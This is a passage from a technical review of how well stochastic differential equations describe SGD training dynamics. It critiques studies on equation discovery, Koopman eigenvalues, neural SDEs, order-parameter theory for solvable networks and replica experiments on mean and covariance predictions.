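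In three of the five problems, the data could not have determined the coefficients. The wave problem has 60,378 library functions and 20 recordings per fit, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. The fit can still predict the next ten steps if they continue in roughly the same direction as the last twenty. Norman and colleagues likewise report that the choice of solver mattered less than whether past steps resembled future ones. They were not looking for a readable equation, and ordinary least squares gave similar results to sparse regression in most of their tests.

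They also find it striking that two dimensions were enough for a structure with 13,824 variables. I find this less surprising, because a short piece of any smooth path lies close to a plane, and LGF uses a new plane in every cycle. The result shows that the path bends slowly over 40 to 70 steps, not that the whole optimisation takes place in two dimensions.

Only the neural network problem had a version with batch noise, which estimated the loss from 5,000 random points per step instead of a grid of 125,000. With more library functions than recordings, a fit can reproduce the recorded gradients including their noise, so this test cannot separate drift from noise either. The test also did not require estimating rates from a noisy path, because LGF records Adam's gradients directly. For gradient descent, LGF uses central differences. On a noise-free quadratic loss with curvature 1 and a learning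 rate of 0.1, these differences give a slope of −1.056, close to the −1.054 of the exact continuous path, but they fail on noisy runs for the reason given earlier.

### Comparing eigenvalues

Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, ask whether two training runs follow the same dynamics in different coordinates. Their method uses the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of the weights change instead of how the weights themselves change. If one step takes the weights from x to T(x), the operator U turns a function g into

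(Ug)(x) = g(T(x)).

U is linear even when T is not, because applying U to the sum of two functions gives the sum of the two results. U therefore has eigenvalues, which describe how patterns in the motion develop. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks by 10% per step. A pattern grows if its eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1, and oscillates if its eigenvalue is complex.

To estimate U, Redman and colleagues put the recorded weights, together with several of their past values, into the columns of a matrix Z, and the same quantities one step later into a matrix Z′. Least squares then gives U ≈ Z′Z⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Z. Two deterministic systems are topologically conjugate when a continuous, reversible change of variables turns the paths of one into those of the other. If each system approaches a stable fixed point, they are conjugate exactly when they have the same Koopman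 eigenvalues. The method correctly matched two optimisers known to be conjugate and separated both from a third that is not conjugate to them.

**Narrow and wide networks.** Redman and colleagues trained networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, using SGD for one pass through the data. The eigenvalues for 5 units differed clearly from those for 40, while those for 10 were closer to those for 40. They conclude that going from 10 to 40 units improves performance mainly by adding capacity, not by changing the dynamics. One statistical test found significant differences, but another, which randomly swapped matched eigenvalues between the two networks being compared, did not. In the second test, 55% of the swaps between 5 and 40 units produced a gap at least as large as the real one, as did 81% of those between 10 and 40.

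The fits also used different numbers of past values per weight: 64 for 5 units, 32 for 10 units and 8 for 40. This keeps the matrices the same size, but with noisy data it could change the eigenvalues even if the dynamics were the same. I would want the comparison repeated with the same number of past values before drawing conclusions about width.

Some transformers trained on modular addition grok, meaning that they fit their training examples early but answer new ones correctly only much later. Keeping the overall size of the weights constant prevents this delay. Redman and colleagues compared training with and without this constraint over the first 100 steps, when losses on new examples were still similar. The unconstrained transformers had a pair of complex eigenvalues larger than 1 in size, which indicates a growing oscillation, while the corresponding pair for the constrained ones had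 size 1. This suggests one might predict grokking early. But the constraint itself changes how the weights move, so the difference in eigenvalues might have little to do with grokking. Comparing unconstrained runs that do and do not grok would help settle this.

### Why eigenvalues give no drift or diffusion

The eigenvalues leave out the form of the drift by design, since they stay the same under a change of variables. Take the equation for a mode amplitude, dw/dt = 2w(s − w), and let y = (s − w)/w. Then

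dy/dt = −2sy.

The two equations have the same eigenvalues, although one is quadratic and the other is linear. The eigenvalues alone determine the rate 2s but not the two terms that drive learning.

The noise can also be undetectable from the average dynamics. In the one-weight example with η = 0.005, the average of x is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, whatever the noise strength. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition does not strictly hold for SGD but say it should describe the average dynamics.

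They could not have estimated the diffusion from their data in any case, because they trained each digit network from ten slightly different starting points with the same batches in the same order. Replicas would have the same starting point and different batches. Runs that share their batches receive the same random sequence, so the differences between them mostly show how sensitive training is to its starting point.

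### Fits that include noise

No published study seems to estimate both the drift and the diffusion of SGD from recorded trajectories and compare them with a theoretical SDE. We therefore have to judge how well the theory matches SGD from partial tests, which check one term or consequence of the equation. Corlouer and colleagues, for instance, find that noise that varies with the weights describes SGD in deep linear networks better than constant noise does. Olsen and colleagues compare forecasts from a derived SDE with the singular values of trained networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) uses theory and simulations to study how a network's internal representations keep diffusing after its performance has stopped changing.

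Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021) made the closest attempt at a direct fit in *Neural SDEs as Infinite-Dimensional GANs*. They trained a neural SDE, whose drift and diffusion are neural networks, to generate paths that another network could not tell from real data. One of their datasets contained the weights of small image classifiers trained by SGD with momentum, recorded once per epoch (one pass through the data). They treated each weight as a separate path.

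The researchers compared the neural SDE with a latent ODE, which has a random starting point but no noise afterwards, and with a third, strongly random model. A classifier separated the latent ODE's paths from real ones almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.011, where guessing would give 0.693. The loss was 0.507 for the neural SDE and 0.676 for the strongly random model. The neural SDE did best at forecasting. A forecaster trained on its paths predicted the last fifth of the real ones with an error of 0.008, compared with 0.081 for the strongly random model and 0.127 for the latent ODE. These results suggest that a good model of weight paths needs both drift and noise. *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs* (2021) repeated the exercise with faster solvers, but the fit was still imperfect, and a classifier told real paths from generated ones about 76% of the time.

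Comparing this neural SDE with the standard SDE would be difficult. Its drift and diffusion act on a hidden state of 96 numbers, from which the model computes the weight, and many different hidden equations can produce the same paths. It also uses one equation for every weight in the network, although each weight has its own gradient, so part of its randomness reflects differences between weights. An epoch is also a long interval. With 60,000 images and batches of 60, it contains 1,000 steps, during which weights along sharp directions could relax many times.

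*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) models weight trajectories as gradient flow and notes that this ignores noise. It gives the standard SDE as a reference process but does not estimate its terms.

### Fits to loss curves

Other researchers derive a formula for the loss from an SDE and then fit the formula. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, start from the standard SDE for a model that is linear in its weights. Up to constant factors, the average loss at training time t is a fixed floor plus

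e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z) [e(z) + σ²] γ(z) dz.

Here e(t) is the part of the loss that noiseless training would not yet have removed by time t, σ² is the variance of the errors in the training labels, and γ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The integral adds up the noise that entered at each earlier time z, and K describes how quickly its effect decays during training.

The formula closely followed the average of 1,000 SGD runs on the linear model under three learning-rate schedules. Li, Chen and colleagues also fitted it to loss curves from language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) uses a closely related formula, fitted to fewer than three training curves, to predict whole curves for new schedules. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026)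 replaces the nominal learning rate with an effective one. With this change, a law fitted to runs that use some methods of controlling weight size also applies to runs that use another.

These formulas are useful for planning training, but a loss curve contains little information about the SDE behind it. By Itô's lemma, the drift of the loss is −|∇L|² + ½η tr(C∇²L). At any moment, the gradient ∇L and the noise covariance C each contribute a single number to this drift, and the curve shows only the sum of the two.

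### Why training runs are harder to fit

Most schedules lower the learning rate during training. Li, Chen and colleagues show that measuring time as the sum of the learning rates so far removes the schedule from the drift and leaves it only in the diffusion, η(t)C. The schedule's effect on the diffusion can still look like an effect of the weights, because the learning rate and the weights change together. Suppose C is constant and the learning rate falls tenfold while a weight grows from 1 to 2. A regression on the weight alone would find that the diffusion decreases as the weight grows, although the decrease comes entirely from the schedule. Dividing the estimated diffusion by the current learning rate before fitting removes this error.

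*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) describes SGD with momentum as a particle with mass and friction under a random force, so its state includes a velocity for every weight. The velocities are easy to record, but the fitted equation must also apply noise to the right variables. *Learning effective stochastic differential equations from microscopic simulations* (2021) simulated such a particle and fitted an SDE that wrongly allowed for separate noise in its position. The fit failed to converge, and the resulting equation predicted paths badly. This is probably because the position changes smoothly, so the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted position noise shrinks towards zero. The optimiser's code shows which variables receive noise directly, and a fit can build this in, much as LGF builds in Adam's update rules.

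A training run passes through most states only once, so LGF fits a new local equation in every cycle. This works for skipping gradient computations, but it never produces one equation for the whole run. Fitting one would require replicate runs, and few published logs contain enough of them.

**Different weights can define the same network.** Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. With 40 hidden units, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders. Two runs from different random starting points can therefore learn the same function with entirely different weights, and averaging their trajectories weight by weight would be meaningless. Norman and colleagues suggest that this kind of non-uniqueness explains why their network's weights followed visibly different paths under LGF and Adam, even though the final solutions were close.

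Deep linear networks have a continuous version of this problem. If a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs ab times its input, the pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) define the same function. Tracking the mode amplitude ab instead of the individual weights removes this ambiguity, but the drift of ab still depends on how the weights are balanced, as in the earlier two-weight example.

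## Order parameters in solvable networks

For some simple networks, theorists can work out which order parameters obey a closed set of equations, and what their drift and diffusion are. These results are useful for testing equation discovery methods, since a correct method should recover them from the network's training logs. They also show that the correct equation is often deterministic.

### When order parameters close

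Closure is plausible when the network's output depends on its input only through a few inner products. In a student with K hidden units, unit i has weight vector Jᵢ. For an input ξ, the student's output depends only on its activations xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ, and the correct answer depends only on the teacher's activations yₙ = Bₙ·ξ, where the Bₙ are the teacher's weight vectors. If the components of ξ are independent standard normals, all the activations are jointly normal with mean 0. Their covariances are the overlaps Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ and Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ, along with the fixed overlaps between teacher units. (The weight vectors have lengths of order 1, so the overlaps need no further scaling.) The average effect of a training step is therefore a function of the overlaps.

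In *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) call such problems projective models, which include logistic regression and two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units.

For students with more hidden units than their teacher, *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* reduces the overlaps to eight order parameters, the smallest number for which its equations closed. Although closed, some of these equations are too long to fit on a page. A regression on powers and products of the overlaps could approximate them over the range of values reached in a training run, but it could not find their exact form.

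Closure also depends on the data. Suppose a linear student has an error of e₁ in a direction where the inputs have variance 1, and e₂ in a direction where they have variance 0.1. Its loss is ½e₁² + 0.05e₂². Under gradient flow, the first term shrinks at a rate of 2 and the second at a rate of 0.2, so two students with the same loss can improve at rates that differ tenfold. In *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) restore closure for inputs with any covariance matrix by using a separate set of overlaps for each of its eigenvectors. The system is easy to solve on a computer, but with 1,000 input dimensions it has 1,000 sets of variables. Real images have very unequal variances, so a few plain overlaps probably would not form a closed system for them.

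Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, give a criterion that can be used to test closure. Under a technical condition, a quantity is locally a smooth function of the chosen observables exactly when, at every point in a neighbourhood, every small change that preserves the observables also preserves that quantity. In the earlier two-weight network, the observable is w = ab and the quantity to test is its drift, (a² + b²)(1 − w). At a = b, a small change that preserves w also preserves a² + b² to first order. At nearby points with a ≠ b it does not, which confirms that w does not close.

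### Why fluctuations vanish with many inputs

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived the equations for a student whose output is the sum of its hidden units' outputs. Each step uses one new example and a learning rate η = c/N, where N is the number of inputs and c is a constant. The weights of unit i change by (c/N)δᵢξ, where δᵢ is the error on that example times the slope of the unit's activation function. Taking inner products gives

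ΔRᵢₙ = (c/N) δᵢyₙ,

ΔQᵢₖ = (c/N)(δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ) + (c/N)² δᵢδₖ|ξ|².

The squared length |ξ|² is a sum of N squares that each average 1, so it is close to N. The last term is therefore about (c²/N)δᵢδₖ, which is of the same order in N as the others. Averaging over examples and dividing by the learning rate gives, in the limit of large N,

dRᵢₙ/dt = ⟨δᵢyₙ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dt = ⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + c⟨δᵢδₖ⟩.

These equations have no diffusion term because the diffusion vanishes as N grows. Each step adds a variance of (c/N)² Var(δᵢyₙ) to Rᵢₙ, and a unit of training time contains N/c steps, so the diffusion is (c/N) Var(δᵢyₙ). The noise still affects the drift of Q through the term c⟨δᵢδₖ⟩, which is the extra term in Itô's lemma.

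Because of this term, a student with as many hidden units as its teacher cannot converge to the optimal solution if c exceeds about 5.4/K, to first order in 1/K. That solution would be stable at any c if the term were absent. The noise also gives each student unit a component unrelated to any teacher unit, which raises the error during the early plateau.

That plateau occurs because the student's units initially learn the same thing. With three units in each network, every student unit reaches an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher unit, and the error stays near 0.02. This symmetric state is unstable, and small differences between the student's units grow by a factor of e every 21.7 units of training time. Saad and Solla started from differences of at most 10⁻¹², which take roughly 570 units of training time to grow to the size of the overlaps. With random starting weights and a million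 inputs, the differences would be about 0.001 and the escape would take roughly 120 units of training time.

An infinite-N theory is least reliable for a finite network during this escape. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated the fluctuations for small learning rates. The variances of the overlaps are proportional to c/N and peak when the student's units begin to specialise. In one example, with two student units and one teacher unit, keeping the finite-size correction to the error below 10% requires a network with more than about 25c inputs if the run has no plateau, and more than about 50,000c if it has a clear one. With c = 1, a network with 1,000 inputs would be well above the first threshold but a factor of 50 below the second.

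The deterministic equations can work well for networks of modest size when training is not on a long plateau. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, derive them for a broad class of models, including two-layer networks and a simple form of attention, and report excellent agreement with simulations at moderate N. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues ran SGD on logistic regression ten times in each of several dimensions, and the runs clustered more tightly around the predicted curve as the dimension increased.

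### The critical learning rate

Ben Arous and colleagues put these results into a general theorem. Let u be a list of order parameters, and let J be the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights. By Itô's lemma, their drift and diffusion are

−J∇L + ½η tr(C∇²u) and ηJCJᵀ,

where the trace is taken separately for each order parameter. The theorem requires both expressions to approach functions of u alone as the dimension n grows, uniformly over all weights that give u a value in a bounded region. Ben Arous and colleagues call the limits the effective drift and the effective volatility. Under some further bounds on the gradients, the recorded order parameters then converge to the SDE with this drift and diffusion.

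The result depends on how the learning rate scales with n. The trace sums noise from as many as n directions, so with noise of order 1 in each, the trace term stays finite at η = c/n, the critical scaling in their examples. If η shrinks faster than 1/n, the trace term and the diffusion both vanish, and the order parameters follow gradient flow.

One of their examples has only two order parameters. Each data point is a noisy n × n matrix λvvᵀ + W, where v is an unknown unit vector, λ is the strength of the signal and the entries of W are independent standard normal variables. SGD adjusts a vector x so that xxᵀ fits the data. Let m = x·v be the overlap with the signal, and let r² be the squared length of the rest of x. Then

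dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²),

dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c).

Setting c = 0 gives gradient flow, where r² goes to 0 and m² goes to λ, so SGD finds even a weak signal if it starts with some overlap. At the critical scaling, r² goes to c, and m² can settle at a positive value, λ − c, only if λ > c. With c = 1 and λ = 0.8, the predicted final overlap is 0.89 for gradient flow and 0 for SGD. With λ = 1.2, it is 1.10 for gradient flow and 0.45 for SGD.

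Sparse regression should find four terms in the drift of r²:

−8m²r² − 8r⁴ + 8cm² + 8cr².

The last two terms come entirely from gradient noise, even though the equation has no diffusion term. Someone who recovered them from runs at a single learning rate could easily mistake them for part of the gradient. Repeating the runs at twice the learning rate would double their coefficients and leave the first two terms unchanged.

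When the data are arrays with three or more indices instead of matrices, the noise term can add a new barrier. If λ is large enough for the signal to be learnable, two unstable fixed points appear at non-zero overlap, and if a run starts with too little overlap, its overlap falls back to zero. As c decreases, these fixed points move towards zero overlap and the barrier disappears.

### Where the noise survives

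A deterministic equation cannot describe a run that starts at an unstable fixed point. In the matrix example, m = 0 is such a point when λ > c, and a random start puts m within about 1/√n of it, where the drift is as small as the noise.

To see both, Ben Arous and colleagues magnify the overlap by defining M = √n m. This multiplies its diffusion by n, which cancels the factor of 1/n that made the diffusion vanish. With c = 1 and r² = 1, the limit is

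dM = 4(λ − 1)M dt + √8 dW,

where W is now a Brownian motion. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process if λ < 1. If λ > 1, the drift pushes M away, and the overlap grows until the deterministic equation takes over.

The noise can affect the outcome of a run long after it has become too small to notice. With λ = 1.2 and a random start of variance 1, the variance of M at time t is 6e^(1.6t) − 5. Noise during training contributes five sixths of the leading term, and the starting weights contribute one sixth. Replicas with the same starting weights can therefore end up with opposite signs of m, and they can leave the starting region at different times. The sign doesn't affect the fit, because x and −x give the same matrix. A deterministic equation fitted to the later part of these runs could be correct and still fail to predict which sign m will have in a given run.

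Gheissari and Jagannath prove that in sufficiently smooth projective models with Gaussian data, the magnified order parameters around any fixed point have linear drift and constant diffusion. This drift and diffusion are convenient targets for sparse regression because a short library of candidate functions is enough to represent them.

However, the recovered coefficients might not apply to other data. Gheissari and Jagannath show that, away from fixed points, the limit depends only on the means and variances of the data, provided that the inputs have independent noise and no weight vector is concentrated on a few inputs. This no longer holds for the fluctuations around fixed points. In their counterexample, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 but a non-zero third moment. This adds a correction of order 1/√n to the drift, which is too small to affect the main equation but becomes a term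 of order 1 when the fluctuations are magnified by √n.

The diffusion can also be degenerate, meaning that noise is absent in some directions or disappears at certain points. Ben Arous and colleagues find this in all of their examples. In the XOR problem, training from a random start leads with probability 29/32 to a classifier with substantial error, and the order parameters then follow a degenerate diffusion. Methods that divide by the diffusion, including the Euler–Maruyama likelihood, need modification in such cases.

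A discovery method that returns a deterministic equation for an order parameter may be correct. In a finite network, however, the diffusion is small but not zero. It is about 0.005 for m near zero in the matrix example with n = 1,500 and c = 1. A few hundred increments are enough to measure it, but a threshold of 0.01 on the coefficients would delete it. Training networks of several sizes helps to show whether a measured diffusion is genuine, since genuine diffusion should fall as 1/n at the critical scaling.

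### The SDE for a mode amplitude

Corlouer and colleagues keep the dimension of a deep linear network fixed and study the noise at a small learning rate by applying Itô's lemma to the standard SDE. They assume Gaussian inputs with identity covariance and fresh examples at every step. They also assume that the weights remain balanced, W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for neighbouring layers, and that the network's overall matrix remains aligned with the target. Alignment means that every cross-mode amplitude, which connects the input direction of one component to the output direction of another, is zero.

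Each mode amplitude w then has its own equation. For depth L and target strength s, the gradient contributes a drift of

μ = L(s − w)w^(2(L−1)/L),

which is the familiar 2w(s − w) at depth 2. With batch size b and label noise of variance σ², meaning random errors in the training answers, the diffusion is

D = (η/b) L² [2(s − w)² + σ²] w^(4(L−1)/L).

The bracketed term is the variance of the error signal from one example. Along the mode, this signal is x((s − w)x + ε), where x is now the input along the mode and ε is the label noise. The signal has mean s − w and variance 2(s − w)² + σ², since x⁴ averages 3 for a standard normal x. All L layers receive the same signal, so their contributions add before squaring, which gives the factor L².

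Without label noise, D is zero at w = 0 and at w = s. It peaks at w = s/2 for depth 2 and at 0.6s for depth 4. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the noise contains information about how far learning has progressed. This is true, but comparing the two formulas shows that, without label noise,

D = 2(η/b)μ².

The diffusion therefore peaks exactly where the gradient drift does, at the steepest point of the learning curve. Anyone who records w could find that point from the slope of w.

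The same relation can make estimates of D misleading. Uncentred squares of single steps give approximately D + ημ², which has the same shape as D but is 50% larger at batch size 1. Full-batch training has no noise, yet uncentred squares would still peak at the same amplitude.

With label noise, D stays positive when w reaches s, and the peak disappears if σ² exceeds s²/4 at depth 2 or 2s²/15 at depth 4. For a component of strength 0.4, these limits are only 0.04 and 0.021.

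The formula predicts that if every weight received independent noise of constant strength, the diffusion of w would be proportional to w^(2(L−1)/L) and would keep rising as the mode was learned. A measured diffusion that falls as w approaches s would rule out this kind of noise.

### A network with two equal weights

The smallest deep linear network can be solved without any SDE. Let the output be abx, with standard normal x, a target of sx + ε and batch size 1. If a = b, each step multiplies both weights by 1 + ηg, where g = x((s − w)x + ε). They therefore remain equal, and the amplitude w = ab changes exactly to

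w(1 + ηg)² = w + 2ηwg + η²wg².

The average of g is s − w and the average of g² is 3(s − w)² + σ². Averaging the change and dividing by η gives the one-step drift

2w(s − w) + ηw[3(s − w)² + σ²].

Simple increments recorded at every step should recover this drift. Expanded in powers of w, it is

[2s + η(3s² + σ²)]w − (2 + 6ηs)w² + 3ηw³.

So regression should yield a cubic term that gradient flow does not have, and slightly different values for the other two coefficients. For s = 1, η = 0.05 and no label noise, the correction at w = 0.5 is 0.01875, or 3.75% of the gradient drift of 0.5.

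Applying Itô's lemma to the standard SDE gives a smaller correction, ηw[2(s − w)² + σ²]. The missing ηw(s − w)² comes from the square of the average gradient, which the modified SDE of Ignashin and colleagues includes. The table compares the coefficients at the same settings. The third row shows what one would get by simulating the standard SDE, recording it once per η of training time and using simple increments, as with SGD.

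| Source of the drift | w | w² | w³ | Drift at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard SDE | 2.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
| Standard SDE, simulated and re-estimated (to first order in η) | 2.2 | −2.5 | 0.3 | 0.5125 |
| SGD, one step | 2.15 | −2.3 | 0.15 | 0.51875 |

The four drifts are close at w = 0.5, but their cubic coefficients are quite different. With a library of 20 functions, a few hundred replicas recorded from w = 0.001 to w = 0.999 should be enough to justify keeping the cubic term for SGD under the log-likelihood rule of Gerardos and Ronceray.

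The exact update can also be used to check the formulas of Corlouer and colleagues. Their gradient drift is correct, but they print the noise-induced drift in two forms, which become η[2(s − w) + 2σ] and η[2(s − w) + σ] at depth 2 and batch size 1. Both must be wrong for this network, because they don't vanish at w = 0, where the exact update cannot change w.

Their diffusion formula, 4ηw²[2(s − w)² + σ²], passes the check to leading order in η. Without label noise, regression should therefore find terms in w², w³ and w⁴. At w = 0.5 and the settings above, the formula gives 0.025, while the exact step variance divided by η is 0.0289, which is 16% higher. The difference shrinks to about 1.5% at η = 0.005.

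Closure fails when the weights a and b are unequal, and SGD reduces the imbalance a² − b² only slowly. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², so it shrinks at an average rate of η[3(s − w)² + σ²] per unit of training time. With s = 1 and η = 0.005, the rate is 0.015 before the network learns the mode, which reduces the imbalance by about 14% over ten units. Once w reaches s, only label noise reduces it further. Replicas started from the same weights will not reveal the problem, because they share nearly the same imbalance.

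### Comparison with simulated training

Corlouer and colleagues tested their SDE on networks made of 12 × 12 matrices, with target strengths of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. They used SGD with batch size 1 and a learning rate of 0.005, and simulated the SDE in steps of 0.0001 units of training time. The formula for D agreed well with what they call the empirical diffusion, even though the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The formula also worked for a network with 24 units in each hidden layer.

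They computed this empirical diffusion as ηaᵀΣa, where Σ is the covariance of the gradient on one example and a is the gradient of w with respect to the weights, rather than measuring it from recorded changes in w. The match therefore shows that the simplified formula is a good substitute for the full one at the weights that training visits, but not that w actually spreads at this rate. They also found that the peak diffusion is proportional to η and to 1/b, but both factors are already part of the quantity they computed. A more direct test would be to measure how the amplitudes of replicas spread, along the lines of Schmid and Murray's ensemble of linear networks.

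The assumptions held only in part. Most cross-mode amplitudes stayed small, but a few peaked while modes were being learned. Some of this is unavoidable, because gradient noise breaks alignment. In a perfectly aligned network of depth 2 with batch size 1, the amplitude from the input direction of mode β to the output direction of mode α has diffusion

η(w_α + w_β)²[(s_α − w_α)² + σ²].

If mode β has not started to grow and the labels have no noise, this is one eighth of the diffusion of w_α. So the mode amplitudes are only approximately independent, although they interact less obviously than the singular values of a weight matrix, which repel one another. The weights became more balanced relative to their growing size, but the absolute imbalance changed little, perhaps because it is repaired slowly, as in the two-weight network.

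After SGD training without label noise, the strongest mode's amplitude was concentrated at its target, as the theory predicts. In the simulated SDE, the amplitude still had some spread, though less than in a simulation with constant isotropic noise. Corlouer and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to the simulation's finite time step, and smaller steps did reduce it. With label noise of variance 0.1, the amplitude under SGD was roughly normally distributed, again as predicted.

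The largest discrepancy is in the speed of learning. SGD took 200 units of training time to learn all the modes, while the simulated SDE took 30. Finite steps are unlikely to explain this at the learning rate used. In the two-weight network, the logarithm of a small amplitude grows at an average rate of about 2s − 3ηs² under SGD and 2s under gradient flow. With s = 1 and η = 0.005, SGD is only 0.75% slower. A larger network has more noise, but a nearly sevenfold difference would still be surprising.

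Different starting weights could easily produce such a gap. At depth 4, a balanced mode of strength s that starts from a small amplitude w₀ takes about 1/(2s√w₀) time units to grow. Most of the experiments used a starting variance of 12⁻³ per weight, but one used 12⁻². The larger variance multiplies the typical w₀ by 144, which makes learning 12 times faster. At depth 2, the same change shortens the growth time of a mode of strength 0.4 by only about 3 units.

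An error in converting steps to time is also possible, since 200 units of time are 40,000 steps of SGD and 30 units are 300,000 steps of the simulation. The simulation might also have had too much noise, which could have pushed it away from its starting point sooner. The spread that remained at the end of training is a reason to check this. Running gradient descent, SGD and the SDE from identical weights, with several runs of each noisy method and time measured the same way in all three, would separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the difference in speed is weak evidence against the standard SDE.

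## Repeated training runs compared with the predicted equations

Replicas are training runs that start from the same weights and differ only in their batches, so gradient noise causes every difference between them. An experimenter can train many replicas, record the mean and covariance of their weights at each step, and compare both with the predictions of an equation whose gradients, curvatures and noise are measured separately. This avoids the bias of estimating drift and diffusion from increments, because the experimenter runs a predicted equation forwards instead of recovering one from data.

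A single run is not enough to compare the variance of the weights with the predicted equations during the descent, but with replicas the variance can be measured at every step. If the weights are normally distributed, the relative error of one measured variance is about 20% with 50 replicas, 9% with 256 and 5% with 800.

In an early experiment from 2018, Li, Tai and E averaged a million SGD runs on a simple quadratic model and compared the average with the exact solution of the SDE. The speed of descent depended on the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, as the SDE predicted. More recent experiments use neural networks and track the covariance as well as the average.

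### What two moments leave open

Even a perfect match of mean and covariance does not single out one SDE. Suppose that replicas start at a minimum, x = 0, and consider two equations:

- drift −x and diffusion 0.1 + 0.5x²;
- drift −0.75x and diffusion 0.1.

In both, the mean stays at zero and Itô's lemma gives the same equation for the variance, dV/dt = 0.1 − 1.5V, so mean and variance alone can't distinguish them, however many replicas are run. But in the long run, the average of x⁴ is three times as large when the diffusion depends on x. The correlation between a replica's present and later positions also decays faster in that case, as e^(−t) instead of e^(−0.75t). If the replicas started away from the minimum, the mean would also differ, because it would decay at these two rates.

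### Eight weights and 800 replicas

Schmid and Murray tested their equations for the mean and covariance on a linear network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices. The target had strengths 2.5 and 1, so the network learned one mode after the other. For each combination of learning rate and batch size, they trained 800 replicas from the same small, balanced weights for 8 units of training time, with fresh inputs at every step. Moving the weights along four of the eight directions in weight space leaves the network's output unchanged, and they removed the spread along these directions before comparing covariances.

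At low learning rates and large batch sizes, both gradient flow and the moment equations predicted the average loss well. With more noise, gradient flow became much less accurate, while the moment equations stayed closer to SGD.

The covariance rose and fell as the network learned each mode, as expected if noise makes some replicas leave the starting region slightly earlier than others. When the stronger mode is half learned, its amplitude grows at a rate of about 3.1, so two replicas whose timing differs by 0.05 differ by about 0.16 in amplitude. The gap closes once both have learned the mode.

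The equations correctly predicted when these peaks occurred but overestimated their height. The error grew with the third moment of the mode amplitudes, which would be zero for a normal distribution, and was largest for small batches. In the noisiest settings, Schmid and Murray's fitted trend puts the predicted peak at more than twice the measured one. The equations probably overestimate the peaks because the replicas that learn early have nearly reached the target while those that learn late are still near zero, and a mean and a covariance describe such a lopsided distribution poorly.

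### A digit classifier with 4,753 weights

Their other main experiment used a small nonlinear network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. After some initial training, they started 256 replicas from one set of weights and followed them for 200 steps, or about 27 units of training time. They repeated this from six starting points at each of several batch sizes. They also checked whether the hidden units had changed order in any replica, and found no such change in the 2,560 replica states they examined at each batch size of 128 or more.

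The predicted mean agreed with the average of the replicas to within the sampling error. This agreement is weak evidence that the equation for the mean captures the effect of noise, because leaving out the covariance raised the error by a median of only 4%, 8% and 13% at three batch sizes, with the largest increase for the smallest batch.

The covariance is a better test. At low and intermediate noise, the equations predicted the variance summed over all weights to within 10%, while that sum ranged over two orders of magnitude. Schmid and Murray computed the gradient-noise covariance, C, from the training examples, without fitting any constant to the replicas. After a single step, the covariance of the replicas is η²C by the definition of SGD, so only its change over later steps tests the equations.

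The total variance is only one summary of the covariance matrix, which has 11.3 million distinct entries. A prediction could get the total right and still put the variance in the wrong directions. Schmid and Murray also did not run the standard SDE, which differs from their equations mainly in sharp directions and might have predicted the total variance about as well.

At batch sizes of 128 and below, the predictions got worse as the distribution of losses across replicas developed heavier tails. With batches of 32, seven of the ten recorded states were unusable because the replicas had diverged. The closure assumes a nearly normal distribution, so some failure is expected here. But heavy tails also let a few extreme replicas dominate the measured variance, and where the sampling error could be estimated reliably, it grew along with the prediction error. The experiment therefore cannot fully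 separate prediction error from measurement error.

Two smaller tests concern the instability at high curvature. In a one-weight example without batch noise, 10,000 runs with slightly different starting points escaped a sharp valley at a learning rate of 0.1 but not at 0.01. The predicted variance blew up during the escape, and Schmid and Murray restarted the equations from the simulated mean and variance three steps later. The equations therefore predicted that the runs would leave the valley but did not describe the escape itself.

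One experiment placed pairs of replicas of a 545-weight network on either side of a point along its sharpest direction and gave both members of each pair the same batch. Subtracting one replica's weights from the other's cancels the gradient noise and leaves only the effect of the batch curvature h. The curvature at which the mean square of this difference started to grow matched the predicted threshold, including its drop at small batch sizes. However, for tiny displacements, one SGD step necessarily multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, so the agreement confirms the formula for one step but doesn't show how real training behaves near the threshold.

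### Directions that stay confined and directions that spread

Ignashin and colleagues measured the variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian. They trained each network with SGD, used full gradients to move it closer to a point where the gradient vanishes, and started replicas from there.

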